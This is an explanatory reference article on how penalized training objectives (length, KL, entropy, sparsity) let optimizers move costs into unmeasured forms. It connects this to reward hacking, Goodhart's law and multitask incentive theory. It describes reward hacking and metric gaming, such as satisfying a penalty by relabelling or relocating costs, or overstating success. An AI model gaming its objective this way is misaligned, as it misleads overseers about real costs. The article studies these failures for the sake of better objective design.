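# Optimizers that shift costs from penalized terms into unpenalized ones

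## What it means to shift a cost out of a penalty

In machine learning, a penalty is a term in a training objective that worsens a model's score as some measured quantity grows, such as the length of its answers or its distance from an earlier version of itself. Designers add penalties because the main objective leaves out something they care about, but the measured quantity is usually only a stand-in for it. For example, a designer who penalizes length may want to save readers' time, and counts tokens (the word fragments that language models process and produce) because they are easy to count. An optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters to improve the objective, can reduce the token count without saving readers any time. Such a change is a cost shift, because the cost still exists in a place or form that the penalty does not measure.

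### The penalized objective

Many of the best-studied penalties act during reinforcement learning of language models. The textbook account is that of Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The model receives a prompt $x$ and samples a completion $y$. A scoring function, often a second network that predicts which answers people prefer, gives the completion a number. The optimizer then changes the model's parameters $\theta$ by a small step:

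$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the policy, the probability that the model answers $x$ with $y$, and $\Psi$ measures how good the completion was, usually relative to the average. Training makes the completion more likely if $\Psi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Over thousands of batches, the policy shifts toward text that scores well.

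A penalty enters by subtraction. The optimizer works on

$$R(x,y) - \lambda P(x,y)$$

where $R$ is the reward, $P$ the penalized quantity and $\lambda$ a coefficient that sets the price. A bonus is the same thing with the sign reversed. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model on an objective of this kind. They subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every hundred tokens, with $\lambda$ at 0, 4 or 8, and added a second penalty, with a coefficient of 0.02, on KL divergence. At $\lambda = 4$ an answer of 250 tokens starts ten points down.

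KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

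Nobody can sum over every possible completion, so developers estimate the average on the right by sampling text from the policy and subtracting the reference's log-probability for that text from the policy's. If the reference gives two continuations 50 per cent each and the policy gives them 90 and 10 per cent, the divergence is about 0.37 (in natural logarithms). Most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback use this penalty as of 2026, according to Lambert, though many set-ups that train reasoning models on checkable answers switch it off.

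Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of about 0.69, and a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of about 0.06. Designers usually want entropy to stay high during training so that the model keeps trying different answers, so they add an entropy bonus, $\lambda H$, to the objective. This is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference, because the KL divergence from a uniform distribution over $N$ outcomes is $\log N - H$.

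Sparsity penalties apply to the numbers inside a network and not to its text. A list of internal activations $h = (h_1, \dots, h_n)$ is sparse if most of its entries are zero. The L0 measure counts the entries that are not zero, and the L1 measure adds up their sizes:

$$\|h\|_0 = \#\{i : h_i \neq 0\}, \qquad \|h\|_1 = \sum_i |h_i|$$

For $(3, 0, -4, 0)$, L0 is 2 and L1 is 7. Gradient descent can't reduce L0 directly, because a small change to a non-zero entry doesn't change the count, so designers often penalize L1 instead and hope for fewer active entries. But L1 can fall while L0 stays the same. Halving every entry halves L1 and leaves L0 at 2, and if the next layer doubles its weights to compensate, the network's output doesn't change.

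### An exact definition

Let $P$ be the penalized quantity and $C$ the cost it stands for, both in the same unit, so that a fall of one in $P$ ought to mean a fall of one in $C$. Train once with a low coefficient and once with a higher one, and write $P_1, C_1$ and $P_2, C_2$ for the averages that result. A cost shift has occurred if

$$P_2 < P_1 \quad \text{and} \quad C_2 - P_2 > C_1 - P_1$$

The size of the shift is $S = (P_1 - P_2) - (C_1 - C_2)$, the fall in the penalized quantity minus the fall in the cost. If $S$ is zero, the whole reduction is real. If $S$ is between zero and the fall in $P$, only part of the reduction is real. If $S$ equals the fall in $P$, the cost has not changed, and if $S$ is larger, the cost has risen.

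To apply the definition, one must fix the exchange rate between $P$ and $C$ before raising the coefficient, because a rate chosen afterwards can make any result balance. $C$ must also include every cost the designer hoped to keep down, even those left out of $P$.

### A writer who pays by the word

Suppose a client commissions a report and, to save the reader's time, deducts a charge from the writer's fee for every word. The reader gets through 200 words a minute, so the client counts a 2,000-word draft as ten minutes of reading. The client then raises the charge, and the next draft is 1,600 words, which the client counts as eight minutes. How much time the reader actually saves depends on how the writer shortened the draft.

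| What the writer does | $P$ (minutes) | $C$ (minutes) | $S$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts 400 words of repetition | 8 | 8 | 0 | Real reduction |
| Joins words with hyphens until the count falls by 400 | 8 | 10 | 2 | Relabelling |
| Moves 400 words to an appendix that the client does not count | 8 | 10 | 2 | Relocation |
| Drops the sources, so that the reader spends 15 minutes checking facts | 8 | 23 | 15 | Substitution |

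In relabelling, the product stays the same and only the measured number changes. The halved activations above are an example inside a network, which still computes the same function. In relocation, the same cost arises somewhere the penalty does not reach. In substitution, the words are actually removed, which saves two minutes of reading, but a different cost rises that the client did not penalize. These three categories and their names are this reference's own, not established terminology.

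Each kind of shift needs a different check. Comparing the two drafts exposes the hyphens, and counting the words in the whole document, including the appendix, exposes the relocated text. No word count will reveal the missing sources, so someone has to think of the checking time first. The boundaries between the kinds also depend on the reader. If nobody reads the appendix, moving text there really does save time. If the hyphens slow the reader down, the relabelling also involves a little substitution.

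Telegraph companies faced the hyphen trick in practice. The International Telecommunication Union's *Telegraph Regulations* (1959), which covered cross-border telegrams, set the tariff by the word and counted some expressions at one word for each 15 letters. *Telegraph Word Counting Examples* gives the French for 2,194, *deux mille cent quatre-vingt-quatorze*, which counted as six words when written apart but three when run together as 32 letters. *Telegram Rules* removed this saving by charging for plain words joined "contrary to the usage of the language" at five characters to the word. The joined number would then be charged as seven words, so it would be cheaper to write the words separately. The *Telegraph Regulations* also allowed a tariff by the duration of the transmission, which is much closer to what a message costs the operator.

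### No intent required

Unlike the sender of a telegram, who knows the tariff, a model in training need not know that a penalty exists. Suppose that one completion in a batch happens to place some of its content where the penalty does not count it. If its reward is as high as that of the other completions and its penalty is lower, its $\Psi$ is higher, and the update makes text of that kind more probable. $\Psi$ does not depend on why the penalty was low. Such completions are then a little more common in the next batch, and the same step repeats. With a sparsity penalty there may be no sampled behaviour, only a gradient that shrinks activations directly.

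*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) uses "optimising" in the same bare sense, for a search process such as stochastic gradient descent that tends to move toward policies with a higher score. Some models can also reason about how their training or evaluation works, and might shift a cost as a result. The definition covers that case because it refers only to $P$ and $C$.

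### Reward hacking, Goodhart's law and trade-offs

Reward hacking is the broader and better-known failure. Researchers call the score used in training the proxy reward, and what the designers want the true reward. A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, places reward hacking where optimization moves probability toward outputs that maximize the proxy while degrading the true objective. Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. Two reward functions are hackable if there is a pair of policies $\pi, \pi'$ with

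$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward. Their example is a robot in a house with three rooms, each worth one point to the owner when clean. If the proxy pays for the attic alone, a robot that cleans only the attic outscores one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, though the owner prefers the latter result by two points to one. If the proxy pays for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible. Leaving something out of a reward is therefore not always harmful, although theorems on omitted attributes show that under suitable assumptions it can be disastrous.

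Almost any realistic proxy is hackable by this standard, so *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a different threshold. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward below what the base policy achieved. In one test case, a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the true reward reflects the patient's health, while the proxy prioritizes the monetary cost of insulin. With no restraint on the optimizer, the true reward fell from about −72,600 under the base policy to −599,000. This reward hacking is also substitution, because the optimizer saved money on insulin by worsening the patient's health.

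Reward hacking and cost shifting overlap in such cases, but each can occur without the other. In a well-known boat-racing game, an agent hacked its reward by spinning in circles to collect power-ups instead of following the course, and no penalized quantity was involved. A cost shift can also leave the true reward unchanged, as with the hyphenated report, which is no worse than the first draft. Under the definition of Skalse and colleagues, a pair of rewards remains unhackable when the proxy rises and the true reward stays level. Pure relabelling therefore falls outside that definition, and also outside the base-policy threshold, even though the client has paid for a saving it did not get.

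Lamparth and colleagues point out that earlier definitions of reward hacking take the proxy as given and do not consider a designer who edits it. A cost shift, by contrast, is a comparison between two settings of the coefficient, so the edit is part of the definition. Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for cases where correcting one bias in a reward redirects optimization onto another. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, covers a more loosely related idea, counting under-investment in unmeasured aspects of quality as a form of reward hacking. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) builds on a version from economics, a 1991 result by Holmström and Milgrom that agents distort their effort toward tasks that others can measure.

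Goodhart's law is older and more general. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the later wording and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. One of their subcategories, metric manipulation, is close to relabelling because someone sets the metric without changing anything else, as when a teacher alters grades.

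Many Goodhart effects don't shift a cost. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that picks its players by height alone. The team gets tall players who are not the best players, because height and skill correlate imperfectly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, imagine a reward model that has learned to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting on its score then yields longer answers that are no better. In both examples the measure has stopped tracking the goal, but to establish a cost shift one must also find the cost that was shifted.

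El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The hyphens resemble the weak form and the dropped sources resemble the strong one, but only loosely, because the distinction concerns what happens as optimization of the measure becomes extreme.

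An accepted trade-off also differs from a cost shift, and penalties exist partly to make such trade-offs. With a penalty of four points per hundred tokens, training favours cutting a hundred tokens whenever the cut loses fewer than four points of reward. If the reward reflects the lost detail, the objective counts that loss at a weight the designer chose. In a cost shift, the objective omits or underweights whatever made the fall in $P$ possible. A designer can also knowingly accept an unmeasured loss. If a client says at the outset that nobody will check the facts, checking time is no longer part of $C$, and a writer who then drops the sources has made a real reduction. It matters that the client said so beforehand. In the published work on correcting reward models, Lamparth and colleagues found that researchers had sometimes attributed substitution to a capability trade-off or to noise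 in the judge that scored the answers.

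## Why an optimizer moves costs to what is not penalized

The usual argument for expecting cost shifts has four premises. A task has several kinds of cost. The penalty measures only some of them. The resources for keeping costs down, such as time, text or computation, are limited, so using them to reduce one cost leaves less for reducing others. And training reliably finds behaviour that scores higher. If all four hold, the optimizer can lower its penalty by letting an unpenalized cost rise, because the objective does not reward keeping that cost down. Economists made this argument about employees long before anyone applied it to machine learning, and they also identified cases in which costs do not shift.

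### Workers with several tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) asks how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts when some of them are hard to measure. In one of its examples, opponents of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication. In a factory, pay per piece can raise output while quality falls, and if the employer inspects for quality, workers may neglect the machines instead. In these cases the employer rewards something measured and loses something unmeasured. Similarly, when a designer penalizes a measured cost, an unmeasured cost rises.

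In their model a worker puts effort $t_1$ and $t_2$ into two tasks, at a personal cost $C(t_1, t_2)$, and earns $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ per unit. The worker adds effort to each task until the next unit would cost as much as it earns. Let $C_{12}$ be the rate at which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other, and let $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ be the rates at which each task raises its own. Then a change in the pay for task 1 affects the effort on task 2 by

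$$\frac{\partial t_2}{\partial \alpha_1} = -\frac{C_{12}}{C_{11}C_{22} - C_{12}^2}$$

The denominator is positive because $C$ is convex, so the sign of $C_{12}$ alone determines whether raising pay for task 1 increases or reduces effort on task 2. If $C_{12}$ is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and effort on task 2 falls as effort on task 1 rises. If $C_{12}$ is negative, the tasks are complements, and effort on both rises. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) compares these dependencies to constraints that link the different qualities of a language model's output.

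Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for weak incentives follows from the same term. Suppose the employer can measure task 1 perfectly and task 2 not at all, and that a further unit of effort is worth $B_1$ on one and $B_2$ on the other. The best rate of pay for task 1 is then

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Suppose $B_1$, $B_2$ and $C_{22}$ all equal 1. The employer should then pay the full value of 1 if the tasks are independent, but only 0.5 if $C_{12}$ is 0.5. The best rate falls to zero as $C_{12}$ approaches 1. If the tasks are complements, the best rate can exceed the full value, and it is 1.5 when $C_{12}$ is −0.5.

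The case where the best bonus is zero explains why homeowners rarely pay builders extra for finishing on time. In the model, punctuality can be measured but attention to detail, which is essential, cannot, and both draw on the same pool of attention. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads the builder to put all of that attention into finishing on time, which makes the job worthless. A fixed wage is better, even if the builder does not mind risk. The equivalent for a penalty is to give it a low coefficient or leave it out. But the result assumes that the builder will do some work without a bonus and, not minding how that work is divided, will divide it as the homeowner prefers. A machine-learning model in training has such a disposition only to the extent that earlier training and the rest of the objective have given it one.

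An employer can also forbid the competing activities, or give the measurable tasks to one worker and the unmeasurable ones to another. Holmstrom and Milgrom use their theory to explain why a magazine might pay a freelancer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage.

### One charge on two channels

A small example shows how much a penalty can move. An optimizer must place ten units of work in two channels, $x$ and $y$, which could be two places where a model writes. The real cost is $x^2/2 + y^2/2$, so each channel gets more expensive as it fills. With no penalty the optimizer chooses 5 and 5, at a real cost of 25. Now add a charge of 4 per unit on $x$ alone, so that the optimizer minimizes

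$$\frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{y^2}{2} + 4x \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + y = 10$$

The optimizer moves work until the next unit costs the same in both channels, including the charge, which means $x + 4 = y$. This gives $x = 3$ and $y = 7$. The penalized quantity has fallen by 40 per cent, but the real cost has risen to 29. The definition of a cost shift uses the cost arising from $x$ rather than $x$ itself. That cost fell by 8, from 12.5 to 4.5, while the total rose by 4, so the size of the shift is 12, equal to the increase in cost on $y$.

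For a charge of $c$ up to 10, the real cost is $25 + c^2/4$. A charge of 1 raises it only to 25.25, while a charge of 10 moves all the work out of $x$ and doubles the cost to 50. An equal charge on both channels leaves the split at 5 and 5, because it adds the same amount wherever the work goes. Since the total work is fixed at ten, an equal charge doesn't reduce the real cost either.

The penalty looks bad here partly because the starting point was ideal. Suppose the reward over-rewards work on $x$ by 4 per unit, as a reward model might over-reward long answers. The optimizer then begins with 7 units on $x$ and 3 on $y$, at a real cost of 29, and a penalty of 4 per unit on $x$ brings it back to 5 and 5. The cost on $x$ falls by 12, but the cost on $y$ rises by 8, which cancels two thirds of the apparent saving. Lamparth and colleagues measured shifts of this kind in preference training.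 The penalty still lowers the total cost by 4, so a designer who removed it after finding the shift would be worse off.

The result also depends heavily on the fixed total. Suppose instead that each unit of work earns 5 and the optimizer can choose how much to do. Without a charge, it again chooses 5 and 5. A charge of 4 on $x$ now reduces $x$ to 1 and leaves $y$ at 5, and the real cost falls from 25 to 13. No cost moves to $y$, because the optimizer doesn't have to make up the work it drops from $x$.

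The result differs from this case when $x$ and $y$ are substitutes or complements. Both can be modeled by adding a term $kxy$ to the cost and setting the earnings so that the optimizer still starts at 5 and 5. With $k$ at 0.5, the two are substitutes, and a charge of 1.5 lowers $x$ to 3 and raises $y$ to 6. With $k$ at −0.5, they are complements, and the same charge also lowers $x$ to 3 but lowers $y$ to 4. Complements can also occur in ordinary work. For example, a client who pays for a report by the word may find that a less repetitive draft is also quicker to check. So before expecting a shift, one has to check whether the unpenalized cost competes with the penalized one for something scarce.

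### Costs missing from the objective

In the two-channel example, the optimizer's objective still includes the real cost of the work it moves. Training objectives often omit the unpenalized cost, and then any penalty on $x$, however small, makes the optimizer move all ten units to $y$.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result of this kind. People value $L$ attributes of the world, and the proxy objective includes only $J < L$ of them. Each attribute $i$ has a floor $b_i$. A cost enters as an attribute with its sign reversed, so its floor is the worst it can get. A constraint $G(s) \le 0$ limits which states $s$ are possible, and $G$ rises strictly with every attribute, so that more of anything uses up room. The proxy rises strictly with every attribute it includes. Their Theorem 1 is then:

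$$\text{if optimization converges to } s^*, \text{ then } s^*_k = b_k \text{ for every omitted attribute } k$$

The proof is an exchange argument. If some omitted attribute $k$ were still above its floor at $s^*$, lowering it slightly would free some room, which the optimizer could use to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The new state would be possible and would score higher, so $s^*$ could not be the end point.

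Theorem 1 depends heavily on its strict constraint, which assumes that giving up any one attribute always makes room for any other and so excludes complements. The theorem also concerns a single fixed objective, whereas a cost shift is a difference between outcomes under two penalty coefficients. After convergence, an omitted cost is at its worst under both coefficients, so raising the coefficient cannot make it worse. A higher penalty can change an omitted cost only before convergence, or while another part of the objective still limits that cost. The theorem therefore explains why omitted costs end up high, but Holmstrom and Milgrom's equations are needed to explain why they rise when someone adds a penalty.

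Pushing an omitted attribute to its minimum is not necessarily disastrous, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. They illustrate the bad case with a recommendation system whose designer cares equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, where the squares of the four can sum to at most 100. Optimizing only ad revenue and engagement quality raised total value for a while and then lowered it. But if none of the four can fall below zero, the best possible total is 20, with each at 5, and optimizing only those two yields about 7.1 for each and zero for the others, a total of 14.1.

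Their Theorem 2 shows that, with low enough floors, the loss has no limit if, for every level of value, the states that satisfy the constraint and reach that level form a closed and bounded set. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because high floors can prevent the harm. In his example, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$ count equally, neither can go below zero, and $2^x + 2^y$ may not exceed 20. Optimizing happiness alone leads to happiness of about 4.25 and beauty of 0. This is a loss for someone who started at 3 and 3 but a small gain for someone who started at 2 and 2. The condition is too strong because it excludes every scale of value on which there is a limit to how bad things can get.

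Neth proposes a simpler test, called Actual Balance. It requires that at least one omitted attribute is now above its floor, and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present. When both hold, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. A designer can ask whether any gain in the penalized quantity would make up for the omitted cost at its worst. Sometimes a gain would. In one case Neth describes, the included attribute is worth twice as much as the omitted one and the two trade one for one, so the proxy's optimum is also the true one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also stresses that the effect of optimizing a proxy depends on the measure, the feasible choices and the environment.

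### Effort outside the evaluation

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, by Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang, applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning to trained AI systems. Four of its five axioms resemble the premises above: output has at least two qualities, the evaluation does not cover all of them, the system responds to the evaluation, and its resources are finite. The fifth is that combining tools adds qualities, because two tools used together can go wrong in ways that neither can alone.

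Let quality $i$ be worth $w_i$ to the designer and $r_i$ in the evaluation. Wang and Huang assume that the system divides a fixed budget of effort as if each quality had an effective weight

$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \gamma r_i + (1-\gamma) w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers } i \\ (1-\gamma) w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

The parameter $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which behaviour follows the evaluation rather than the designer's aims. The distortion index is $D_i = \tilde{w}_i / w_i$. Every uncovered quality has the same index, $1-\gamma$, which is lower than that of any covered quality. Wang and Huang prove that, when effort has diminishing returns, uncovered qualities never get more effort than the designer would want, and the overall result is worse than the best possible. Keeping a cost down counts as a quality, so the system spends too little effort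 on reducing an unpenalized cost.

They hope to compute the index before deployment, taking $r_i$ from the gradients of the reward model and $w_i$ from expert judgement. They read a value above 1 as too much effort on a covered quality and a value below 1 as too little, but this can't be right in general. Suppose two qualities are each worth 1, the evaluation gives 0.5 to one and omits the other, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. The indices are 0.75 and 0.5, both below 1, but two qualities cannot both get too little of a fixed budget. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the covered one gets 69 per cent of the effort, although an equal split would be best. The indices are informative only when compared with each other, and even then a quality with a high index can get little effort because its true weight is small.

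If every pair of tools interacts, $T$ tools introduce at least $T + T(T-1)/2$ qualities to evaluate, which is 55 for ten tools and 5,050 for a hundred. Evaluators who can cover two qualities per tool reach at most 36 per cent of them with ten tools and 4 per cent with a hundred. If the number of qualities they can cover grows more slowly than $T^2$, the share they cover tends to zero as $T$ grows.

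Low coverage does not by itself mean large distortion. The count treats trivial and dangerous interactions alike, and the proof that some distortion exists doesn't establish that it grows as coverage falls. A single overall score that added up every cost at its true weight would leave nothing out, yet Wang and Huang treat such a score as covering just one quality. What a score covers depends on which costs can change it, not on how many numbers it contains.

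### Wrong prices on every cost

Even when every cost is penalized, an optimizer can still shift costs if the penalty rates are wrong. With penalties of 4 on $x$ and 1 on $y$, the two-channel optimizer settles at 3.5 and 6.5, and the real cost is 27.25. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in general in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. Their "tradeoff proxies" rise with every attribute that people care about but exchange one attribute for another at different rates than people would. Optimizing a tradeoff proxy always leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse, but people may value some points on that frontier very little. Cross and colleagues prove that when the possible states are bounded, every point on the frontier can be reached by optimizing some tradeoff proxy. In their example,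 an agent that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction can end up serving as many meals as possible and giving up satisfaction completely.

Two further results drop the attributes and let the proxy differ from true value only in rare states. At a railway junction with four possible settings, a proxy can match human values on three and still give its top score to the setting that makes two trains collide. In a continuous world, a proxy with a narrow spike at the worst state can give that state its top score and still pass the test of agreement, however strict the test is. These results prove that bad proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues say they don't show how likely training is to produce one, and they call the spiked proxy unnatural. The restaurant example is a more useful warning for someone setting coefficients, because wrong exchange rates between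 penalties are an ordinary mistake.

### How well the models describe training

Most of these theorems concern the limit of optimization, and real training stops well before it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which a highly capable agent with a fixed, imperfect objective produces a catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. Under these conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount makes outcomes valuable as well as safe. They also consider most recorded cases of reward hacking benign. A designer who raises a coefficient can therefore use the limit theorems to predict the direction of the effect but not its size.

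The economic models also assume an agent that surveys its options and picks the best division of effort, which gradient descent does not do. In reinforcement learning, it can strengthen a way around the penalty only after some sampled completion has taken it. If the model never writes in the second channel, penalizing the first can only favour completions with less in the first. Wang and Huang answer that a system need only behave as if it were maximizing their formula. They suggest applying a standard economic test of whether any objective could explain a set of choices, to check whether the system's use of tokens stays consistent as budgets and prices change. A system that failed would not fit the model, but one that passed could still be maximizing something other than a sum with their effective weights.

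Evidence from systems that have already been trained is limited, and some of it is negative. In the experiment in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), two language models worked on short tasks with automatic checks and did not game the metric by overstating their success. That result concerns how existing models respond to incentives, not what thousands of training updates would select for. The paper predicts that gaming will matter more in long deployments where an agent controls its own reporting, a setting the experiment could not test.

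Relabelling fits the effort models least well because it needs no scarce resource. The network with the halved activations gives up nothing to lower its penalty. The closest human case in Holmstrom and Milgrom is a South Carolina teacher who gave her pupils the answers to the state's tests in 1989, which raised the scores without taking effort from the rest of her teaching. Ample resources may therefore prevent relocation and substitution, but they do not prevent relabelling.

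## What a KL penalty charges for and what it leaves free

An optimizer cannot reduce a KL penalty by rescaling a network's activations and weights without changing its output, because the penalty depends only on the probabilities that the model gives to texts. The divergence is still a proxy, though, since developers add the penalty mainly to limit the damage from errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the hope that the reward will stay roughly accurate if the policy stays close to the kind of text that the reward model learned from. But the penalty depends on how much more probable the policy makes a text, not on what the text goes on to do.

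### The policy that the penalty favours

Write $\beta$ for the coefficient on the KL term, as most of the literature does, and take a single prompt. The optimizer looks for the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_y \pi(y) = 1$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this in a few lines, with a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ for the constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

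$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \mu = 0$$

and solving for $\pi(y)$ gives the optimal policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each text by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy, one scores 0.1 more than the other, and $\beta$ is 0.05, the split moves from 50–50 to about 88–12. A text that the reference policy never produces still has zero probability, however high its reward.

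Small changes in the coefficient $\beta$ can greatly change how often the optimal policy produces rare texts. Suppose a flaw in the reward gives one kind of answer one point more than every other, and the reference policy produces that kind once in a million attempts. The optimal policy produces it 99.8 per cent of the time when $\beta$ is 0.05, 2.2 per cent when $\beta$ is 0.1, and about 0.015 per cent when $\beta$ is 0.2. So a modest increase in the coefficient can suppress such answers almost completely, provided the designer knows roughly how many points the flaw adds. Training may not reach these rates, because a run of a hundred thousand samples will probably never contain a one-in-a-million answer.

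### A sum over tokens

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the log ratio for the whole text is a sum:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that implementations usually apply each token's KL penalty at that token, while the reward arrives once, at the end of the answer. Designers can also penalize only some tokens, such as those of the written reasoning. The penalty depends only on the total divergence over the penalized tokens, so a divergence of 5 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) is penalized equally whether it comes from a thousand tokens at 0.005 each or from one token that the trained policy always chooses and the reference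 policy would have chosen one time in 148.

In practice the divergence is concentrated on few tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, was close to zero at more than 98 per cent of token positions for one version, SimpleRL, and at more than 83 per cent for the other, DAPO. The team then had the base model answer a set of competition problems, but used the SimpleRL model's choice of token where the two models disagreed strongly. Changing about 38 tokens per answer, under 4 per cent of the total, raised accuracy from 8 per cent to the SimpleRL model's 25 per cent. Inserting about 29 of the base model's tokens into each of the SimpleRL model's answers erased the gain.

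The DAPO run had no KL penalty, so this concentration can't be a way of avoiding one. It seems to be how this kind of training changes a model, since ordinary fine-tuning on example answers changed many more positions. But it means a small total divergence can accompany a large change in performance, and the total doesn't show which positions changed. *SAVeR²* (2026) measured KL position by position for this reason. Earlier safety training had mainly altered the first few tokens of an answer, and the paper's method keeps the divergence high throughout the reasoning and the answer on safety prompts.

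If the KL penalty is averaged over tokens instead of summed, padding the response lowers it. A divergence of 10 nats over 250 tokens averages 0.04 nats per token. Adding 750 tokens that match what the reference policy would have written lowers the average to 0.01, although the total divergence is still 10 nats. A summed penalty slightly favours short answers, because each additional token on which the policies differ increases the penalty.

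### Rare outcomes are cheap

Now divide all possible outputs into two groups, say those that contain a certain harmful action and those that do not. A lemma in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) splits the KL divergence exactly into a part for the balance between the groups and a part for changes within each. If training changes only the balance, raising the harmful group's probability from $q$ to $p$, the cost is

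$$p \log \frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \log \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

For $q$ of one in a million and $p$ of 1 per cent, the first term is 0.092 and the second is −0.010, so the total is about 0.08 nats. Changing the probabilities of two synonyms from 50–50 to 70–30 also gives a total of about 0.08 nats. Yet in a service that answers a million requests a day, the harmful action would go from happening once a day to ten thousand times a day.

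The penalty restrains how often the action occurs, since the KL divergence would reach 13.8 nats if the action became certain. It doesn't restrain severity, because the formula includes neither the action's reward nor its harm. The penalty is the same whether the action is a rude remark or the deletion of a company's records. Other measures give very different values for the same change in probability. The chi-squared divergence, for example, would be about 100.

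### Rewards with heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues worked out what follows when rewards can be extremely high. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is an error. A reward distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability $\bar F(x)$ of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, which means that

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{sx} \bar F(x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } s > 0$$

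Theorem 1 of *Catastrophic Goodhart* states that for any heavy-tailed reference distribution, any target $M$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a distribution whose mean is above $M$ and whose KL divergence from the reference is below $\varepsilon$. The proof raises the probability of exceeding a high threshold $t$ to $c/t$, which adds roughly $c$ or more to the mean. As $t$ grows, the KL divergence shrinks to zero.

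When $c = 10$ and the chance of exceeding $t$ is $1/t^2$, a threshold of 1,000 means raising that chance from one in a million to 1 per cent, which takes the 0.08 nats of KL divergence given above. A threshold of a million brings at least the same gain with 0.00015 nats. If the chance is instead $e^{-t}$, a light tail, either threshold requires about 10 nats. By Theorem 2, limiting the KL divergence also limits the mean reward whenever the tail is light.

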